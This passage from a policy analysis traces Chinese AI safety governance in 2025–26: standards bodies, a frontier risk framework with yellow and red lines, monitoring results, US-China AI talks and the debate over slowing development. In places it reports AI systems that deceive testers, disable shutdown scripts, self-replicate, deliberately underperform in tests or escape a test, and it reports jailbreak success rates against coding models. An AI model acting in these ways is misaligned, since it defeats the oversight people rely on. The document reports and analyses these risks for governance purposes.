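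Zhou does not control the agenda. AI Safety in China lists four deputies, who come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police ministry research institute and a government centre that tests IT security. Most have backgrounds in cybersecurity or policing. TC260's six priorities for 2026 reflect that mixture. They include agent safety and guardrails, personal data, the grading of applications and chatbots that imitate people. None is devoted to loss of control or to weapons.

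Standards for AI agents can still address frontier risk indirectly. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agent standards, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report covers 11 threats, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, and proposes eight standards. It is mostly about ordinary failures, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which engineers would also need against a system that pursued its own aims. TC260 had dropped a passage on long-term risks when it began turning its 2024 tests into a national standard, so even this indirect coverage was an advance.

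A rival committee under MIIT released a plan in March 2025 for standards on topics including interpretability, agent safety and risk classification, most of them due within two to three years. The competition may speed up the work or leave companies with two sets of requirements.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. This proposal from outside government included the thresholds that the companies' pledge lacked. It applies Zhou's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should advance as fast as capability. The thresholds are yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark risks that nobody should accept.

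These lines divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer may release the model with routine safeguards and continuous monitoring.
- In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and restrict release.
- In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

Evaluators place a model by looking at where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. An ability harmless in a closed laboratory may be dangerous in an agent with access to the internet. The laboratory applied the method to seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. Most of these match the red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024.

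In the laboratory's first tests, no recent model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication, and most models reached it for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks without deeper study. These results are well over a year old and do not describe the models of late 2026.

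Unlike the December pledge, the framework includes a stopping rule, but nobody has to follow it. Its publishers chose the lines themselves, and the laboratory cannot enforce them against another developer. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, because it builds large models itself and understands how they work. But it also competes with the companies whose models it might judge, and Triolo found little public evidence that it could demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release.

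### What the monitoring found

Concordia AI started regular measurements of models from Chinese and foreign developers in late 2025 with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform combines scores for a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards into a risk index, so the index can rise because a model becomes more capable or because it refuses less. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the first results and compares the highest index in each field with the level a year earlier.

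| Field | Rise in the highest risk index over the year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in every field. The risk index for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in some fields, which suggests that Chinese developers improved their safeguards as their models grew stronger.

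The figures for 2026 are less reassuring. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A second version of the platform launched in July, so new tests may account for part of the jump, but the direction has been the same since the first report. Concordia AI helped write the framework and sits on the working group, which gives it a reason to want attention for these risks, but few other organisations publish comparable measurements of Chinese models.

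CAICT, the state think tank, has tested one danger in detail, the misuse of coding models. In July 2025 it examined 15 open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated the risk of one as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get past their safeguards. The test was close to the kind the scientists' red line on weapons required, because it measured how much a model helped an unskilled person.

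### Where frontier risk still ranks low

In November 2025 the same think tank, CAICT, proposed setting priorities by a harm's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT ranked leaks from chatbots in some industries as a medium priority on this basis, and loss of control over AGI as medium to low. CAICT considered loss of control extremely severe but unlikely soon, though it did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A method that multiplies severity by near-term likelihood will tend to postpone work on a disaster that might leave no time to prepare once it became likely.

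In February 2026, CAICT added a section on frontier safety to its benchmark, covering deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and its first results were about agents on phones and other devices. As ChinAI points out, CAICT usually hides the names of the models it tests, which keeps companies willing to take part but prevents the public from knowing which models are dangerous.

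Companies have disclosed little about their safety work. Concordia AI found in its 2025 survey that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developors had published details of their safety assessments. Individual companies have shown some signs of change since, though these cases do not replace the 2025 count. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and MiniMax described their approach to safety in their stock market listing documents. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot AI's Kimi. According to Tsinghua CISS, the centre that Fu Ying led, DeepSeek's head Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have also spoken publicly about AGI and safety evaluation.

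Alvin Wang Graylin, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, took a bleaker view after visiting Shanghai in July 2026. In his section of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as obeying the rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. People close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought Chinese views on safety had evolved a great deal. But Triolo wrote mostly about research institutes and evaluators, and Graylin about companies and regulators, who decide which models reach the public.

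Adoption policy gives companies a stronger incentive than any of these documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. The State Council's "AI+" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan repeats the Politburo's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, but only the adoption targets have numbers and dates. Those targets cover agents, whose risks TC260 addressed in a separate appendix in September 2026.

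### What the law requires in late 2026

China has several binding rules on AI, but none specifically requires developers to test whether a model could escape control or help someone build a weapon. The 2023 generative AI rules require providers to assess the safety/security of services offered to the public, mainly their content. In October 2025, the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI concluded that the clause signals the importance of AI but gives developers no new duties.

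Ethics review is the closest thing to a check on development. On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued final rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to have AI ethics committees that review projects before work begins. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that exception. An institution may pay an outside centre to do the review, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A committee could question a project that might lead to an uncontrollable system, but whether it does will depend on standards that CAICT and another state institute are still preparing.

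Guidelines that the CAC issued with other departments in May 2026 come closer to addressing loss of control. They tell developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines concern agents that people already use and set no thresholds for catastrophic harm.

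The CAC can write detailed binding rules quickly when it sees a harm as urgent. It published a draft on AI companions in December 2025, finished it in April 2026 and brought it into force on 15 July. Companies may no longer offer minors a virtual partner, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI companion services. No comparable rule exists for frontier models. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who analysed the 2023 rules, says China does not require regular red-teaming of these models. ChinAI quotes her as saying that the system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

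Legal scholars have proposed stronger duties for the comprehensive AI law. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophic failures, including loss of control. Zhou Hui, who leads that group, would let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend the development or use of a technology that threatened human survival. In April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University proposed a much shorter law that leaves most details to later rules, while two articles in state media argued that China was not ready for a general AI law. The planning official who in November 2026 promised faster work on the law mentioned safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, but the government has not said whether they will include thresholds or a duty to stop.

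## Xi at the Shanghai conference, talks with Washington and the argument over slowing down, July 2025 to November 2026

While standards committees at home wrote voluntary guidance for developers, China's leaders began to bring AI risk into their diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, for the second year running. No official of his rank had attended before 2024. According to Concordia AI, whose staff were in the audience, Li argued that people should always control AI and called for more agreement between countries on how to balance development with safety. He had said much the same in 2024, but two new proposals accompanied the 2025 speech.

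### The Action Plan and a new organisation

The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points on international cooperation. Xi's 2023 Initiative had mostly set out principles, and the Action Plan added some methods. Its safety provisions include:

- shared platforms for safety tests, with results that countries would recognise mutually
- risk assessment, emergency response and a global framework for sharing information about threats
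- more research funding for interpretability, transparency and safety
- systems for tracing misuse
- safety guidelines and a compliance system for open-source communities

When the Action Plan came out, China Media Project repeated its scepticism about shared views on safety and disputed Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's statement that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." That scepticism suits China's domestic rules better than the Action Plan. A foreign government would hardly recognise a Chinese test for "core socialist values", so shared tests would have to measure dangers that both sides accept, such as help with cyberattacks.

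The plan's main weakness was that nobody had to carry it out. The organisers issued it under the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could not identify any ministry responsible for it. None of the listed provisions would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. But people in the safety community, including Zhou Bowen and CnAISDA's guests, returned to the idea of mutual recognition in 2026.

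Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. State media gave three goals for it: cooperation on innovation, a narrower gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and better coordinated governance. Safety was not listed as a goal. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international bodies, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, invited other countries to help design the organisation, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies among the major challenges in AI. The audience was largely from developing countries, and the organisation seems to have been meant mainly for them.

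The Action Plan also supported two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. China was backing the UN as the centre of AI governance while proposing another body that it would host. The two aims are compatible, but a Shanghai headquarters would give Beijing influence over the agenda that it doesn't have in New York or Geneva.

### Scientists and officials in Shanghai

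Members of the safety community had no visible part in drafting either proposal, but they had good access to officials that week. Before the conference, Geoffrey Hinton, apparently on his first visit to China, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Andrew Yao and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined them. Hinton later told science ministry officials that AI must stay under human control. The official accounts don't record which dangers they discussed. Concordia AI thinks loss of control probably came up, since Hinton focused on it in his public speeches.

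Zheng Nanning's keynote speech is better evidence, because Zheng had lectured the Politburo on AI in April. He said that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. The speech shows that the leadership had chosen a lecturer who took recursive self-improvement seriously, though it doesn't show that he gave the Politburo the same warning three months earlier.

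On 25 July the scientists' dialogue, IDAIS, ended its fourth meeting with a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Brian Tse signed it, along with a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun. Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly been about future dangers, but this time the signatories wrote that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

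Two smaller events mattered more for what came later. Concordia AI held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups, Fu's centre at Tsinghua (CISS) and Xue's governance institute. The participants discussed how countries might handle an emergency involving advanced AI, under a rule against attributing remarks to anyone afterwards. The Chinese companies' safety pledge also gained a promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and exchange methods for assessing risk, and five more companies joined the original 17. The revised pledge refers to risks in "frontier fields" without specifying the fields, and no longer mentions agents and robots.

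### The Beijing summit of May 2026

By early 2026 the Chinese and American governments had not formally discussed AI risk for almost two years, since their one round of talks in Geneva. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who had pushed for such talks under Biden recalls that Beijing was reluctant at first because it resented American export controls. It changed its mind when it realised that other countries expected the two strongest powers to lead and that it would give up little by talking. The Trump administration dismissed AI safety entirely when it took office.

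Chinese experts asked for the talks to resume. In January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a new official dialogue at Davos, and in February Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Just before Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the People's Daily described AI safety risks as a shared challenge for China and the United States.

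On 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo's reason, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), was that the two leading AI powers should work together on the technology's development and governance. He did not list any risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit does not mention AI, though it covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of China's market to American beef.

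Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the American position. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that he ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda before the summit. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and advised both countries to "check brakes before setting off", much as Ding Xuexiang had compared safety to a car's brakes in 2025.

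Bessent's aim was awkward for China because Chinese companies release open models that anyone, including non-state actors, can use. An American negotiator who took the aim seriously would eventually have to ask Beijing to restrict some of those releases.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang 2026) counted the agreement on AI among the Trump-Xi summit's few concrete results. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concluded that the leaders had dealt only lightly with AI and cyber competition. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm this.

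### What Chinese experts wanted from the talks

Several Chinese experts published proposals around the time of the visit. These were not statements of government policy, but they are useful to compare with what the two governments later agreed.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, thought a broad framework for cooperation was unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects where both sides faced the same danger. Her suggestions included technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises simulating AI emergencies, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She worried, among other things, that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered the break-in.

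Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the November 2024 agreement that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers could join it, and China and the United States could work out more detailed controls. Sun thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses were unacceptable. He also wanted them to assess risks that cross borders, including loss of control over AI agents.

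Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, but would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. She also opposed using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. That objection would apply to Bessent's aim if the Americans interpreted the aim broadly.

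The most alarming essay came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a respected foreign policy think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security. It drew on the International AI Safety Report and warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argued that only China and the United States could bring other countries into an effective system of governance. This argument combines the scientists' concern with the government's interest in status, since it makes China indispensable to the solution.

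CICIR's essay contrasts with an article published the same year by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who put political security first. The two are compatible, because the platform Chen proposed for monitoring AI risks could in principle also be used to detect loss of control. But an official who had to choose between them would have to follow Chen, because his article sets out the priorities of a ministry with agents and a budget, and CICIR, as a think tank, can only advise.

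### Xi at WAIC in July 2026

In July 2026 Xi attended WAIC for the first time. A premier had opened the two previous conferences, so Xi's presence raised the event's political standing again. Concordia AI named him first in the headline of its summary of the main AI safety news from the conference. Xi addressed the safety of Chinese technology there and also promoted its open release. Graylin and colleagues include an analysis by Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, of his strategy of open AI and what it means for competition with the United States.

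The community was also prominent at the conference. Concordia AI held a forum on the safety of frontier models and agents, where Zhou and Xue appeared with Yoshua Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. They discussed topics including open weights and recursive self-improvement. Bengio and Fu had clashed over open models in Paris the year before. Xi's support for openness made the question more pressing for Chinese scientists, who could hardly campaign against a policy he supported.

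In August CISS and its American partner, Brookings, published a report on AI in the two countries. The introduction to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) repeats, almost word for word, Guo's May statement on why the two AI powers should work together. CISS can supply ideas to the Foreign Ministry, and it also carries the ministry's language to an American audience.

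### The Washington summit of September 2026

Chinese officials gave some attention to frontier risk shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. On 10 September Concordia AI led its newsletter with a report that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Four days later TC260 published the third version of its safety framework. Chinese and American teams then discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. The setting suggests that economic officials had a large role in the talks, as Bessent did on the American side.

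Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to a Xinhua report carried by Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he said that on AI the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", work together to prevent misuse, and maintain human control over the technology. The first point is an indirect criticism of export controls. The other two are similar to points in the scientists' statements.

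The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The table lists their records alongside those of the May and November meetings.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet; Bessent describes future talks on "AI protocols" |
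| Washington, 23–25 September | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for SI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi calls for coordination against AI security risks and for lasting human control | Bessent reports agreement that people must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

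ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts from September, which match almost clause for clause except for the name of the technology. Trump, who dislikes the term AI, had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text still uses "AI", as does Xinhua's bulletin from the next day, *Urgent* (2026). The American term is therefore not evidence that the two governments had decided to discuss superintelligence in the scientists' sense.

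Of the measures the governments agreed on, the incident channel most closely matches what the community had proposed. Concordia AI and its partners had held a workshop on crisis coordination in July 2025, and in May 2026 both Xiao and Cai had asked for communication about incidents. This doesn't prove that the governments took the idea from the community, since hotlines are a familiar tool of diplomacy between nuclear powers and American experts had been in the same discussions. The experts more plausibly contributed by working out a case for such a channel, which officials on both sides could use when they needed something to agree on.

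Each government described the channel in a single sentence that did not define an incident. The definition would affect who needs to be involved. A channel for cyberattacks would need security agencies at both ends, while one for models that escape from tests would also need people who could get information quickly from OpenAI or DeepSeek. Beijing's gap between expertise and authority would make the second kind harder to run.

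State media welcomed the agreement but described its purpose in familiar terms. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary published on 1 October, lists disinformation, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse as spreading risks. It does not list loss of control, although it later proposes that the dialogue cover whether systems are safe and controllable. It also argues that technological and trade barriers between the two countries only raise the cost of innovation.

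Fu's old partners at Brookings took up the practical questions in October, when experts met there to look for ways to make the new dialogue useful, as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Members of the community had spent years discussing these subjects with Americans, but Xinhua's announcements of the May and September agreements and its account of the Shenzhen meeting do not name any scientist or safety expert as a participant in the official talks.

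### Shenzhen and the talk of guardrails

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi repeated that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. In the same account, Trump listed "super intelligence" among areas for cooperation, between energy and a statement about Taiwan. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a sharper contrast, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

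Reports differ on what the two leaders agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they would establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but had not gone into what superintelligence meant. It does not describe what the guardrails would require, and Xinhua's account does not mention them. BigGo Finance aggregates financial news, so its headline is weak evidence of a joint commitment.

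Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would extend the 2024 nuclear agreement to conventional forces, a wider subject than the one Sun had proposed to deepen. It is also much vaguer. A nuclear launch decision is rare and easy to identify, but armies would have to decide which operations count as major and whether a person who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved". The Chinese account includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement.

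Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue, which the governments had scheduled for November. The presidents' conversation may have taken its place. Three days before the presidents met, the US Department of Commerce moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that George Chen, a consultant at the summit, thought farm trade was much easier to make progress on than AI or chips.

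### The argument over slowing down

In the United States, the debate had moved beyond communication to slowing AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios later reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Such an effort would need China's participation, because American developers would be reluctant to slow down while Chinese competitors caught up.

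Some Chinese experts already held views that could support a slower pace. In his 2025 WAIC speech, Zheng argued that faster deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight and make systems harder to explain. Xiao wrote in May 2026 that the idea of an AI race gives developers the wrong incentives and increases mistrust. Cai observed that when two countries each seek security through a technological lead, both may end up less secure. All three identified the problem that a joint slowdown is meant to solve. But Xiao and Cai proposed limited cooperation and did not ask anyone to stop building stronger models.

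Zhou's "AI-45° Law" comes closer to a rule about pace. It requires a developer whose safety work has fallen behind to speed up that work or hold back its models. Speakers from China usually emphasise the first option. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng of the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. He probably would not have praised it in the same way if Zhou had presented it as a case for slower growth.

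The official line in autumn 2026 was to compete and talk at the same time. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete. China Economic Net called for healthy competition to drive innovation and for using the dialogue to manage the risks. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen contain nothing about the speed of development.

Beijing had strategic reasons to be suspicious of a slowdown. China was behind the leading American laboratories, and a pause that held both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead. Bessent gave grounds for this suspicion when he argued, in the same interview in which he praised the military agreement, that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down for a government that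 was also restricting its access to chips and describing its models as a threat. This objection would be weaker against a plan that limited only the most advanced systems, since China could then continue to catch up, but it would be harder to win support for such a plan in Washington.

Chinese public opinion on slowing down is difficult to gauge, though Chinese readers have access to the American arguments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential WeChat account, published an earnest and rather breathless summary of a long essay by Amodei on AI's dangers the day after it appeared in January. But this interest doesn't show that readers support a pause. Wang argues that China's debate about AI is quiet because of political control, not because people consent to the policy. If that is right, the lack of a visible Chinese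 movement for slowing down is poor evidence of how many scientists or engineers would favour it.

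## How far the community has changed Chinese policy

By 2026 Chinese official texts described AI systems that deceive their testers and disable their own shutdown scripts. One obvious explanation for the change is that scientists had warned of such behaviour for years, but researchers have proposed others. The table lists four explanations and what each predicts. Some proponents accept more than one.

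| Explanation | Who holds it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists brought ideas home | Singer and colleagues | Official texts adopt specific concepts after Chinese scientists have met them abroad, and drop those that clash with domestic aims |
| China wanted a seat in world governance | Singer and colleagues, as the likely main reason for state support of CnAISDA | Frontier risk appears mostly in diplomacy and costs Chinese companies little |
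| The state wants control of information and society | China Media Project, Lee | Binding rules cover content and public order, while loss of control stays in voluntary texts |
| Chinese models became strong enough to worry leaders | Singer and Sheehan, in part | Official concern follows Chinese breakthroughs and incidents |

### Ideas that scientists brought home

Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about AI safety can spread into a different political system without a treaty if they "complement rather than challenge national interests". The best evidence for this is three borrowings that are unlikely to be coincidental. AI Frontiers reported that in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its frontier risk tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Experts at a Chinese national laboratory cited the scientists' Venice dialogue when they explained TC260's first framework.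 The Chinese companies' December 2024 pledge covers most of the same topics as the Seoul commitments but omits thresholds and a duty to stop.

Chinese officials have not turned any of the scientists' most expensive demands, such as a fixed share of research budgets for safety, into a binding rule on catastrophic risk. Proposals for human control and emergency response, which do not commit anyone to specific spending, did reach the top leadership.

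It is hard to tell how much of Chinese scientists' concern about AI risk came from abroad. Some of it may have developed independently. Huang Tiejun wrote about self-improving machines in 2015, years before Chinese scientists signed foreign statements, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that common sense about such dangers tends to be shared across countries. But Huang's article came out after Stephen Hawking's warning had reached the Chinese press, and his 2021 paper with Gao Wen relied heavily on Nick Bostrom's work.

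Members of the community have gained access. In January 2026 the People's Daily printed a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Access is weaker evidence of influence than a changed decision. Singer and colleagues suggested a stricter test in June 2025, writing that the World AI Conference that July would show how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The premier spoke about human control at the conference, but its Action Plan was not binding, so by that test the community had gained attention but little action.

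### The path of "human control"

One phrase can be followed from an expert committee to Xi himself.

| Date | Source | Words | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms, by MOST's expert committee | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | People's freedom to refuse an AI service or halt a system |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Advice to make systems more predictable |
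| July 2026 | Xi at WAIC in Shanghai | "always remain under human control" | Attention to risks within AI and risks that arise from it |
| September 2026 | Xi in Washington | AI must be kept under "human control" | Joint work with the United States against misuse |

A committee led by Xue Lan, with Zeng among its members, used the phrase two years before it appeared in Xi's Initiative, and it remained in use through five years of changes in AI policy. The Straits Times treats Xi's remark in Shanghai as a sign that concern about loss of control had reached China's highest-level political messaging.

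The shared wording cannot show that Xi's drafters took the phrase from the committee. Unlike a citation of the Venice dialogue, the words are too ordinary to identify their source. Xi had called for "controllable" AI in 2018, so both texts may draw on his language. Diplomats had also spent years debating human control of autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and the Foreign Ministry would have known the term from there. To settle the question, historians would need drafts, minutes or an account from someone who wrote the Initiative, and none of these is public.

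Influence can also run from officials to experts. On 4 July 2026, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI and that the risk of human extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Xi spoke about human control in Shanghai the same month. Human control had been official language since 2023, so the two speeches do not show that Zeng influenced Xi. A scientist who wants to warn of extinction is safer using words the leader has already approved.

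The meaning of human control also changed. The 2021 norm was partly about letting customers stop dealing with a machine. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, under which users keep the final say over an agent's decisions, may be a closer successor to it than anything Xi has said. Lee asks "whose control?" of Xi's version, which could cover control by an engineer who can stop a system or by a Party committee.

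### A seat in world governance

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and they call the association "a passport to important conversations". Their account of how ideas spread therefore already gives status a large role. An interviewee made a related point to China Media Project in 2024, saying that the leadership no longer treated AI governance mainly as a matter of public opinion that it could leave to the CAC, and had come to see it as a question of national power and geopolitical position.

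The early events fit well with the idea that China wanted a seat in international AI safety talks. At Bletchley Park, China signed a text that required nothing of its companies, and CnAISDA launched with an English-only website. Wanting a seat also explains why China needed a body focused on frontier risk, since the first safety institutes had been set up to study that risk.

Texts written for Chinese officials are harder to explain as attempts to impress foreign diplomats. The national emergency plan of February 2025 told officials to monitor AI safety alongside animal epidemics. In mid-November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk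 in such an authoritative outlet. Gao and Huang had used the same idea in an engineering journal five years earlier.

The Qiushi article may represent only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slower development. It appeared a few days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so diplomacy may have affected the timing. But the article was probably not meant only for foreigners, because the journal's role is to instruct Party members.

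### Control of information and society

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, says that Americans debate how to balance speed with safety, while the Chinese debate how to balance it with control. The Party wants companies and local governments to adopt AI quickly but fears that this will weaken its control over information, data and social order.

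Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, which put political security first among six categories of risk. Chen warned that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread fast and set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI down. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the aim of preserving Party control. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

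This explanation best fits what Chinese law requires. The CAC has binding powers over content and has used them repeatedly, while thresholds for catastrophic risk remain voluntary. Lee points out that companies have adjusted accordingly. A developer can lose its business now for breaking a rule on political content, so it gives less attention to dangers that may arise in future models.

The technical standards are harder to explain this way, because a censor has no obvious use for TC260's passage on models that deliberately do worse in tests. In 2025 the CAC's website carried an expert commentary on the principle of "preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, the commentary presented the principle as protection against risks to human survival and referred to AI "breaking loose".

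A machine nobody controls is also one the Party doesn't control, but if defenders of the explanation relied on that point, any safety text would count as evidence for it. The claim about priorities can be tested, and the pattern of enforcement supports China Media Project and Lee. That pattern doesn't show that officials who write about loss of control mean something else by it.

### Stronger models at home and abroad

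Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle of control and growth in which Beijing tightens its hold on technology companies when both its technology and its economy look strong. After DeepSeek released R1, the leadership was confident about technology but growth stayed weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had diverged.

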